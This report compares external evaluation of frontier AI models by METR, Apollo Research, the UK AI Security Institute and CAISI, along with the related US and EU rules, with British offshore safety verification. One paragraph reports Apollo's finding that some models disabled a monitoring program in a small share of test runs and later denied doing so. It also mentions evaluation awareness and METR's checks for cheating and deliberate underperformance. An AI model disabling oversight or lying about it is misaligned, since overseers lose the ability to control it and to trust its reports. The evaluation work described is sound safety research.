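# How outside assessment of frontier AI models compares with offshore safety verification

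## What offshore verification requires

In offshore verification, an independent specialist examines the equipment that keeps an oil or gas installation from burning, exploding, collapsing or polluting the sea. British law requires this for every installation, from design to dismantling. Outside bodies such as the research groups METR and Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now examine the most capable AI models. They work under agreements, an EU code and American state laws that are only a few years old. This report compares their work with offshore verification in the independence of the examiner, the scope of the examination, its timing, and the follow-up to its findings. It also examines how well verification has worked offshore, since it may be a poor standard for comparison.

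A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time; laws usually define the category by the amount of computing used in training. The company that trains the model is its developer. During training, the developer saves successive versions called checkpoints, and the one an outsider tests may differ from the version later released to the public. A system card is a document the developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Internal deployment is the developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release. In this report, "evaluator" means an outside body, private or governmental, that examines AI models, and "verifier" is used only for the offshore industry.

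### From certificates to verification

Outside inspection of British offshore installations goes back to the 1965 collapse of the Sea Gem, a drilling rig prospecting for gas in the southern North Sea. *Offshore critical barrier identification; management of their continuing suitability and their verification* (Potter and Holroyd, 2017) describes the certification system that the government introduced in 1971, modelled on the classification of ships. The Department of Energy, which then regulated the industry, appointed six Certifying Authorities to judge whether each installation was fit for its purpose and remained so. The installation's operator or owner, whom the law calls the duty holder, chose and paid one of the six, and the Department audited the authorities' work.

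A certificate did not guarantee that a rig was safe. Potter and Holroyd, both of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, recall a semisubmersible rig that operated without the leak detection meant to reveal cracks running through its critical structural members. The designers had advised on leak detection, but the duty holder had not understood why it mattered.

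On 6 July 1988, fire and explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. Richardson and Bowker's *Assurance and Verification Practitioner's Guide* lists the changes that followed, including the transfer of responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992. Those regulations introduced the safety case, a document in which the duty holder demonstrates that it has the risks of a major accident under control. No installation could operate unless the regulator had accepted its safety case.

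Verification dates from 1996, when the Offshore Installations and Wells (Design and Construction, etc.) Regulations amended the 1992 safety case regulations. The amending schedule, *Modification of the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, inserted both the verification scheme and a legal test of the examiner's independence. Anyone who reads the 1992 regulations in their amended form can therefore easily date verification four years too early. Certification continued for some years after the 1992 regulations came in, because Cullen had recommended that it run alongside the new safety cases at first and that the regulator decide its future later.

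Under the old system, Certifying Authorities used government guidance to judge whether an installation as a whole was fit. Under the new one, a verifier follows a scheme written for a particular installation and concentrates on its barriers against a major accident. The duty holder now appoints the verifier directly, which, as Potter and Holroyd point out, moved responsibility for the verifier's competence from the regulator to the duty holder. In this one respect British law became less strict in 1996, because the state no longer decides which firms may do the work. The firms themselves hardly changed, and the four that did most of the verification of operating installations in 2017 had all been Certifying Authorities.

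*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* replaced the 1992 regulations in April 2006 and kept verification. In response to the 2010 Macondo well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, the European Union issued a directive that made verification compulsory throughout European waters. Britain implemented it through *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, which came into force on 19 July of that year. They apply in the territorial sea and on the continental shelf; the 2005 regulations still govern estuaries and other internal waters, according to HSE's code of practice, *Prevention of fire and explosion, and emergency response on offshore installations* (2016). Because the directive was also concerned with pollution, the "safety-critical elements" of the older law became "safety and environmental-critical elements", or critical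 elements for short. Later amendments extended the 2015 regulations to carbon capture and offshore hydrogen. Leaving the EU made almost no difference to verification; regulation 9, the central provision, now refers to "marking" instead of "CE marking".

### The cycle, step by step

Offshore verification involves three parties. The duty holder is the operator of a production installation or the owner of any other kind of installation, such as a mobile drilling rig. The regulator for oil and gas is HSE acting jointly with the Secretary of State. The verifier is an "independent and competent person", in practice a company that employs engineers.

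The duty holder first records every critical element of the installation, as regulation 9(4) of the 2015 regulations requires. A part is critical if its failure could cause a major accident or contribute substantially to one, as with a platform's legs, or if one of its purposes is to prevent such an accident or limit the harm, as with gas detectors. Software can qualify on either ground. A "major accident" is a fire, explosion, toxic release, loss of well control or major structural damage that kills or seriously injures someone or has a significant potential to. The term also covers certain diving accidents and the serious pollution that any of these events causes. The duty holder must also record, as "specified plant", any fire-fighting and emergency plant that does not meet the definition of a critical element.

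The duty holder must then invite the verifier to comment on the list. If the verifier thinks something is missing, or objects on any other ground, it can express a reservation. The duty holder does not have to change the list, but it must keep a written record of the reservation, and that record matters when the safety case goes to the regulator.

The verification scheme, a written plan for the verifier's work, accompanies the list. Either the verifier draws it up or the duty holder does so in consultation with the verifier, and the duty holder again notes any reservation about its content. Schedule 4 requires the scheme to provide for the principles for selecting the verifier, the flow of information to the verifier, the nature and frequency of examination and testing, record keeping, and review of the scheme. The regulations set no frequencies, so the scheme determines how often a fire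 pump, for example, is tested, based on engineering judgement about that installation.

Under regulation 9(2), the verifier examines the critical elements themselves, with tests "where appropriate", and the papers behind them, such as designs, specifications and certificates. It also examines work in progress, which for a new platform means visiting the yard during construction. The duty holder still does its own maintenance and testing, which the industry calls assurance. The *Assurance and Verification practitioners' guide 2018* (2018), from the cross-industry body Step Change in Safety, describes assurance as what the duty holder does to confirm that its critical elements are suitable, and verification as the outside check on that process. According to Richardson and Bowker, who prepared verification schemes at the engineering consultancy Atkins, verifiers inspect equipment, witness tests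 that the duty holder's people carry out, and read maintenance records. The duty holder must give the verifier the information it needs and enough authority to do its job (regulation 10(2)).

After an examination, the verifier sends the duty holder a written report on what it examined and tested, what it found, what remedial action it recommends, and any way in which the duty holder is breaking the scheme's standards. The duty holder must then take "appropriate action" and record what it did. The two may disagree about what is appropriate, since the duty holder may solve a problem in a way the verifier did not recommend. But the records must show both the recommended action and the action taken, and the scheme must ensure that both are reported to a suitable level of the duty holder's management, so it would be unlawful to report a finding only to the maintenance supervisor.

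Before construction of a production installation, the operator sends the regulator a design notification that describes the verification scheme and gives a first list of critical elements, with the performance required of each. The regulator replies with comments or states that it has none, and the operator must take any comments into account in the safety case.

The safety case must reach the regulator at least six months before a production installation starts operating, unless the regulator allows less. For a mobile rig or other non-production installation, the period is three months before it moves into position. The operator must also submit a statement under regulation 17(3), declaring that the list of critical elements and the arrangements for maintaining them are suitable, or will be. It may make this declaration only after considering the verifier's reports and any reservations about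 the list or the scheme. Potter and Holroyd call this a governance statement and trace it to the EU directive. The operator may overrule its verifier and still sign, but it cannot leave the objection for engineers to settle among themselves.

HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, guidance for inspectors written under the earlier regulations, says that the regulator's acceptance of a safety case rests on its assessors' professional judgement and does not guarantee safety. The duty holder must "demonstrate" that it controls the risks, which HSE takes to mean "show" rather than "prove". HSE checks that the safety case contains the required information, that its demonstrations are not deficient, and that nothing on its face points to an unaddressed breach of the law. HSE does not go out and verify the contents before accepting them, which is why it treats an intentionally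 misleading safety case as a serious contravention. At this stage, the verifier and the duty holder physically check the critical elements.

Duties continue after the regulator accepts the safety case. If the case changes materially, the duty holder must refer the change to the verifier for further comment and, if the regulator asks, report the outcome. Duty holders must also review the safety case thoroughly every five years. Potter and Holroyd suggest that a verifier's letter of reservation could itself be a significant enough change to send the case back to the regulator. HSE also carries out inspections, and one of the guides it uses to judge operators deals specifically with the management and verification of critical elements. The inspectors' guidance from the 2005 regime sets out the failures that should lead to enforcement, including an incomplete list of critical elements, a scheme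 that nobody has put into effect, a verifier who lacks competence or independence, and missing records.

### One firewater system through the cycle

On a hypothetical gas platform, a deluge system protects a module full of gas-processing equipment. Pumps lift seawater into a ring main that runs around the platform. When detectors sense a fire, a valve opens and water flows into a network of dry pipes, then out through 200 open nozzles over the equipment.

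A verifier examining such a system needs to know what it has to achieve. The duty holder writes this in a performance standard, which HSE describes as a statement, in words or numbers, of the performance required of a system, a piece of equipment, a person or a procedure. The standard should be measurable and auditable, and should cover, where appropriate, what the item does, how reliable it is, how much of the time it is available, and whether it would survive the accident it exists to control. HSE does not set the figures, because they depend on the installation. Richardson and Bowker favour a layout that puts each requirement beside the duty holder's check and the verifier's. Part of a standard laid out this way for this platform might look as follows.

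| Required performance | Duty holder's own check | Verifier's check |
|---|---|---|
| Each fire pump delivers 1,000 cubic metres an hour at 12 bar | Capacity test every year, against the pump's original curve | Witnesses the test or reviews the record |
| The deluge valve opens within 10 seconds of a confirmed fire signal | Function test every six months | Reviews test and maintenance records |
| Fewer than 3% of the nozzles are clogged | Full-scale test with water every 12 months | Witnesses the test and checks the count |
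| Pumps and ring main still work after the explosion assumed in the design | Regular inspection of supports and protection | Examines the design calculations and inspects the supports |

The flow, the pressure and the ten seconds are illustrative. The 3% line and the yearly pump test come from Offshore Norge's *Recommended guidelines for water-based firefighting systems* (2015), a Norwegian industry guideline with no force in British law. The intervals for the valve and the full-scale test follow the minimum in ISO 13702, an international standard that the guideline cites.

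Before the design is final, the operator puts the deluge system on its list of critical elements, since the system's purpose is to limit a fire. Suppose the list names the pumps, pipes, valve and nozzles but leaves out the software that opens the valve when a detector sends a signal. The verifier expresses a reservation. The operator notes it, agrees, and adds the software. The verifier then checks the hydraulic calculations and visits the yard to look for faults such as blocked pipes. The Norwegian guideline warns that welding rods, transport plugs and forgotten blanking plates can be left inside firewater pipes during construction and block the flow. Before start-up, the operator tests the firewater supply once at the largest demand the design allows for, with several systems drawing water at once.

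In the platform's fourth year, the full-scale test finds 14 of the 200 nozzles clogged, or 7%. Seawater corrodes carbon steel pipes from the inside, and the rust is about ten times as thick as the metal it replaces. When water rushes in, flakes of rust break loose and lodge in the nozzles. The guideline sorts test results into three bands. Below 3%, the operator cleans the nozzles, looks for the cause and tests again. Between 3% and 10%, it must also take corrective measures and reconsider how often it tests. Above 10%, or at least 21 nozzles on this platform, it should clean, upgrade or replace the system, and consider either compensating measures or a halt to production in that module until it has fixed the fault.

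The verifier, who watched the test, reports the 7% and the breach of the operator's own 3% standard, and recommends replacing the worst of the pipework. Suppose the operator cleans the nozzles, passes a retest and leaves the pipes alone. That may be defensible for a while, but the record now shows that the operator cleaned when the verifier had recommended replacement. After a second bad result a year later, the operator would find that choice hard to explain to an inspector. A good verifier would watch for that pattern. *Offshore Deluge Systems* (2025), an alert from Step Change in Safety, advises duty holders to ask whether anyone is reviewing and challenging trends in nozzle blockage over several years.

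If the operator later adds equipment and a new branch of nozzles to the module, the change may be material to the safety case. If so, the verifier comments again before the cycle resumes. The cycle continues until the platform leaves the site.

### Four tests from the text

Under regulation 2(7) of the 2015 regulations, a person counts as independent only if they meet two conditions. Their work must not involve judging anything for which they are or have ever been responsible, or anything on which their objectivity may be compromised. They must also be far enough removed from any management system with present or past responsibility for the thing being examined to remain objective. Under the 1996 wording, responsibility disqualified an examiner only where it might compromise objectivity, but under the 2015 text any responsibility for the thing examined is enough. The verifier must also be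 competent, which requires sufficient technical ability for the task and enough qualified and experienced staff, who must themselves be independent. HSE tells its inspectors that nobody may examine an item and then carry out the resulting repair, although two people from one company may divide the work if the company has robust systems to keep them objective.

The definition does not consider who pays the verifier. The duty holder chooses and pays it, just as duty holders paid the Certifying Authorities before 1996. By this standard, accepting a fee from an AI developer would not by itself disqualify an evaluator, but having helped to design the safeguards it now assesses would.

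Regulations 9(2) and 9(4) together require a written list of everything that could cause a major accident or that exists to prevent or limit one, an outsider's comment on whether the list is right, and an examination that covers the listed elements, the documents behind them and work in progress. A thorough examination of whatever the company chooses to present would not meet the test, because the examiner must also have a say on what the company has left out. Critical elements are hardware and software, so outside verification of an installation does not extend to the company that runs it. The safety case must also provide for audits of the management system, but under regulation 16(3) the auditor may be an employee of the duty holder, so long as the auditor is sufficiently independent of that system.

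The list and the scheme must be complete before the design of a production installation is complete, or before a mobile installation enters British waters to operate there (regulation 9(5)). Any material change must go back to the verifier (10(4)), and the scheme stays in effect for as long as the installation exists (10(6)). Operation may not begin until the regulator has accepted the safety case (17(1)), but the law does not make the verifier's approval a condition of operation. An AI evaluator that cannot veto a model's release is therefore in the same position as an offshore verifier, except that offshore a regulator can veto operation.

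Follow-up is the most detailed of the four tests, set out in regulations 9(2)(d) to (g), 9(3) and 17(3) and Schedule 4. The examiner must report its findings and recommendations in writing. The company must act on the report and record what it did, and the findings must reach a suitable level of its management. Reservations must stay on the record. After considering what the examiner wrote, the company must tell the regulator that its critical elements are suitable. The 1996 text covered most of this in a single phrase, "the taking of appropriate action following reports". The 2015 text specifies who must act, who must record the action and what a report must contain.

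All of those duties fall on the duty holder. The verifier has none of its own under the regulations, as HSE's guidance on the 2005 version stated, and inspectors look at its work as part of their inspection of the duty holder. Under regulation 14, a duty holder prosecuted over its scheme can defend itself by proving that someone other than an employee was at fault and that it took all reasonable precautions itself. The prosecutor can then charge that other person with the offence, and the wording does not exclude a verifier. The verifier's reports go to the duty holder, and HSE's inspectors can study them, as they did in the pilot inspections that Potter and Holroyd describe, but the reports are not published, and the verifier has no duty to tell the public what it found.

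## Who examines frontier models today

Four outside bodies do much of the publicly known examination of frontier models. METR and Apollo Research are private groups, while the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI are government units. All four need developers' consent because none has the legal power to demand a model, a document or an interview. Smaller specialists also take part, such as SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and Irregular, which tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

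### Two private groups and two government units

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. METR began by measuring what agents can do, from small code edits to AI research. It now also asks whether an agent might do something no human intended, and whether anyone would catch it. Donations pay for most of its work. It accepts free use of models from AI companies but no money. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

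METR's reports on individual models cover a narrower group of companies. It lists 15 reports between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve were done in partnership with the developers, all on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three covered Chinese models, DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen, without the companies' involvement. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so an evaluator with suitable hardware can test them without an invitation, but only after release.

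Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, specialises in scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal its developer does not share. In one of its tests, a model is given a goal, then finds a file describing a monitoring program that restricts what it can do, and is able to switch the program off. In December 2024 Apollo reported that some leading models did so in a small share of runs, and that some later denied it when questioned. Such tests are much less useful if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Apollo has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and Google named it as one of the outside assessors of Gemini 3.

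The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government set it up after the first international AI safety summit in 2023 to test the capabilities of the most advanced models and the risk of their misuse (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Its staff work on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and the strength of developers' safeguards. It has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It has none of the powers of a regulator such as HSE, whose inspectors can board an installation without the duty holder's agreement.

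CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, and focuses on national security risks. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. By October 2026, the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but most documents about its agreements use the older name.

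### One engagement from start to finish

METR evaluated GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. The evaluation began with an invitation from OpenAI, as private engagements usually do. A developer decides whether to have a model examined, by whom and how soon before release. An offshore duty holder also chooses its own verifier, but it is required to have one.

METR and OpenAI then made a confidentiality agreement. An evaluator promises to keep technical and commercial details secret because it learns about an unreleased product. This agreement also gave OpenAI the right to review METR's report before publication.

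OpenAI then gave METR access to the model. Evaluators normally send their tests to a model over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's computers. They often receive an intermediate version, called a checkpoint, because training or safety work is still under way. METR could also read GPT-5's reasoning, the working notes it produces before answering. METR sent OpenAI a list of assumptions that it could not check from outside, such as that training had not made those notes misleading about the model's behaviour, and OpenAI responded to them. An offshore verifier in a similar position could ask for the design files, and the duty holder would have to supply what the verifier needed.

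METR had GPT-5 attempt software and research tasks that human professionals had already been timed on. It estimated that the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was a little over two hours of human work. Its researchers also read records of the runs to look for cheating and for signs that the model was deliberately performing badly. They concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, escaping human control or sabotaging its developer's work.

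Finally, the evaluator shares a draft of its results with the developer, which corrects factual mistakes and points out anything confidential. METR published its own report on the day of GPT-5's release, and OpenAI summarised the findings in the system card. In some engagements, the only report is a passage in the system card, which the developer writes or edits.

A CAISI evaluation begins in much the same way, but NIST says that developers often supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals do not hide dangerous abilities. Evaluators from other agencies may also take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists, regularly gives feedback. Some of the work can take place in classified settings. The government may therefore learn more about a model than METR would, but it might publish none of what it learns.

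### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* notes that CAISI had by then renegotiated the earlier two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements provide for evaluation before and after release and for joint research. In its announcement, NIST mentions no minimum period of access and no duty to submit every new model, and it describes the agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements".

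CAISI became less stable soon afterwards. In June, several officials, including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, ordered it to stop publishing its reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, Senator Budd raised the matter with Cairncross and with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department why CAISI had also removed documents about its agreements with developers. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on press releases to learn what a developer has promised CAISI.

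CAISI has also lost two directors. The administration dismissed the first in April 2026, only days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, left after a few months. ABC News reports that Fall resigned, but Khanna, citing press reports, wrote that the White House had ousted both men. The head of NIST was acting director in November.

CAISI has meanwhile moved closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry.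 Others expect the centre to gain influence, and perhaps money, by being closer to the president. The agreements depend on CAISI, whose leadership and reporting lines changed several times within a year of the agreements' renegotiation.

### Britain's agreements and the September dispute

The British government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). The memoranda cover work with the institute and wider cooperation on AI. They are statements of intent and give the institute no legally enforceable right to access a model.

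In September 2026 the White House strained these arrangements by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported on 25 September that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared them with partners. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) adds a second reason, that American authorities should check American companies' models first. Citing *Politico*, it says that the companies did not object and that Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that this was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

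On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the administration had changed its mind and developers could again give the institute early access. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions about the report, so the evidence for the reversal, like that for the original request, comes from press accounts.

In June, lawyers at Skadden had judged Britain's testing to be voluntary but more institutionalised than the American version (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). The institute does have a larger budget and a steadier record. But a request from another government interrupted its access to models from two of the leading developers for about two weeks, and it had no legal means of insisting on access. In the North Sea, a duty holder must allow verification even if a foreign government asks it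 to keep the verifier away.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order is mostly about cybersecurity. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to prepare a test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government.

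The test is classified. Officials use it to set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting others, decides which models exceed it and so count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. General release may come later. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

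Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory system of licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Agencies therefore cannot use the order to make release depend on a test, though Congress could still pass a law that did so. Levi and colleagues point out that the order contains no penalty for companies that stay out, but warn that these companies may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. This could be a real incentive to take part for a company that sells to the government, although it is much weaker than a ban on operating.

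The government finished the framework on time but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 4 August that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret but does not classify the framework, which many observers had expected to read. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

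After companies met officials on 4 August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan would exempt these models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that discussed the framework with officials, but the White House announced no agreements afterwards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished.

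In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the NSA's double role. Its director helps set the threshold and then decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models independently, while the agencies keep the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. It accepts that adding another assessor would take time and money, but argues that these centres already have the contracts, secure buildings and staff.

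The proposal would separate the roles of duty holder, verifier and regulator in the American tests, as offshore safety verification already does. Developers would not have to take part.

### What developers promise, and who stays outside

Developers also make commitments in their own safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for outside testing of dangerous capabilities when OpenAI judges that a release warrants it and that suitable testing is "available and feasible". It has a similar provision for outside attempts to break the company's safeguards.

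The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to publish regular risk reports arguing that the risk from its models is acceptable. In certain circumstances, outside experts must review a risk report with little or no redaction. This commitment is firmer than OpenAI's, and it covers the company's reasoning as well as the model. However, Anthropic itself wrote the conditions that trigger a review, and said when it introduced the policy that its models at the time did not meet them. It has tried out such reviews anyway, and METR lists reviews of developers' risk assessments as a separate line of its work.

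Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves the use of outside testers largely to the company's judgement. In practice, Google gave the UK institute early access to Gemini 3 in 2025 and obtained outside assessments from Apollo and others. The companies wrote all of these policies themselves and can rewrite or abandon them, which an offshore duty holder could not do with its verification scheme.

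The table compares developers' dealings with the two American evaluators. For METR, it counts only reports on particular models, not wider pilot assessments. Two of METR's reports cover both OpenAI and Anthropic, so those reports appear in both companies' rows.

| Developer | METR's model reports, to September 2026 | CAISI agreement, as announced by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9, in partnership | August 2024, since renegotiated |
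| Anthropic | 5, in partnership | August 2024, since renegotiated |
| Google DeepMind | None | May 2026 |
| Microsoft | None | May 2026 |
| xAI | None | May 2026 |
| Meta | None | None |
| Amazon | None | None |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | 3, without the companies' involvement | None |

OpenAI and Anthropic have the longest record of outside examination and therefore the most published criticism. A lack of outside reports on a company doesn't show whether its models are safe or dangerous. Meta and Amazon have at least taken part in METR's pilots, and xAI has given METR access to models. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one only the following month, so its agreement with CAISI is a considerable change.

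DeepSeek and Alibaba have the weakest ties to Western evaluators. Chinese rules require providers of public chatbots to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities, but the assessment focuses on the chatbots' output. Outsiders can test these companies' open models more freely than any closed American model, but only after release, when nobody can recall the copies that users have downloaded.

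### Release without an examiner

An offshore duty holder that stops working with its verifier after a disagreement must find another, whereas an AI developer in the same position can go without an evaluator unless the EU code or a state law provides otherwise. Neither British law nor Executive Order 14409 prohibits a company from releasing a frontier model that no outsider has examined.

Under a White House accord, SpaceX (the owner of xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

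Voluntary access has still achieved much. CAISI carried out its 40 or more evaluations without any power to compel developers, who gave it models with their safeguards removed. They might have resisted giving these to an inspector who could take enforcement action. NIST also says it drafted the agreements to be flexible so that testing can keep up with a fast-moving technology. A statute that fixed the tests in detail could be out of date within months. The offshore regulations avoid this problem by leaving the details to each installation's scheme, so compulsory testing need not be rigid.

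Assessment that depends on consent works less well when cooperation becomes burdensome or politically awkward, as it did for the UK institute in September. Relying on consent also makes gaps in coverage hard to see. HSE can check which installations in British waters have verification schemes. Under Executive Order 14409, however, the threshold for a covered model is secret, so outsiders cannot list the models that the government should have been offered or check which ones it received.

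## What the EU Code and American rules require

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the only set of rules examined here that expects a developer to bring in outside evaluators before releasing a frontier model. California requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, and New York will do so from January 2027, but neither state requires developers to use them. The White House accord on hiring auditors leaves much about the auditors' work undefined.

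### The AI Act and its code of practice

Companies can use the Code to comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 55 of the Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models "with systemic risk" in the EU. They must evaluate each model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps on decimal numbers). These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market by then.

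Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, and the Act's preamble allows for either internal or independent external testing. The duty to appoint outsiders comes from the Code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as voluntary. A company that signs can follow the Code to show that it complies with the Act, which reduces its paperwork and legal uncertainty. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states in its objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

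### Outside evaluators under the Code

A signatory to the Code must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. The Code's safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every assessment must cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The signatory adds any other systemic risks it identifies. Appendix 3.5 requires qualified, independent outside evaluators to test the model "with regards to the systemic risk", in addition to the company's own tests. On a natural reading, a biosecurity firm's tests would not satisfy this requirement for cyberattacks.

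An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in its management, and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. Contracts and conflict-of-interest policies must protect that freedom. The Code sets no figure for how much income from one customer amounts to dependence.

To qualify, an evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, and suitable information security. An evaluator that will see confidential material must also agree to protect it. Appendix 3.4 suggests that individual testers could show expertise through a doctorate or recognised publications, a published test that others use, or three years' work in the field. The Code creates no accreditation scheme or official list of evaluators. The developer decides whether a candidate qualifies, much as offshore duty holders have done since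 Britain stopped appointing Certifying Authorities.

A developer may do without outside evaluators in two situations. One is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the harm could occur, or know of any change in the model's abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, though the Code lets developers disregard minor gains if, and only if, they do not materially increase the risk. Suppose the reference model scores 80 on a general benchmark and 60 on a biology benchmark. A new model that scores 78 and 59 could qualify. One that scores 90 and 75 would almost certainly need outside testing.

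This exemption suits small, cheap versions of existing models and should rarely help a company that is releasing its most capable model yet. Its weakness is that the reference model need never have been examined by an outsider. A model can serve as the reference if it reached the market before the Code was published, provided that the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A developer could therefore skip outside evaluation of a model because it is similar to a predecessor released in early 2025 after internal tests alone. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

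The other situation is when a developer looks early and promptly notifies the evaluators it identifies, but still cannot appoint a qualified one. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The developer may then go ahead with internal tests, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is sensible in a field with few evaluators, but it also means that a developer need not delay a release if evaluators are scarce or decline the terms on offer. British law has no such exception for a duty holder that cannot find a verifier.

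### Access, time and the report to the AI Office

The Code requires developers to resource outside evaluators to the same standard as their own testing teams. Evaluators should have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards if one exists. Where appropriate, they should also see the model's written reasoning, its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), its gradients (how small changes to its weights would alter its output) and the raw scores used to select each word. They should receive relevant information about training data and earlier test results, enough computing power to repeat their tests, and engineering help to fix faults that make a model look weaker than it is. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluator's questions and the model's answers without permission, which stops it from training the model on the test.

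Appendix 3.4 also requires enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of a period appropriate for most risks and methods, so a developer that allowed ten would not automatically be in breach but would have to argue that ten were enough.

The developer must record all of this in a Safety and Security Model Report and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and whether outside evaluators' findings influenced its decision to proceed. It must also describe the access and resources the evaluators received, unless the developer arranges for them to tell the AI Office directly. It must include any available evaluators' reports, as far as confidentiality agreements permit, and the evaluators keep control over publishing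 their findings. The developer must also explain its choice of evaluator or, if it used none, which exemption applied.

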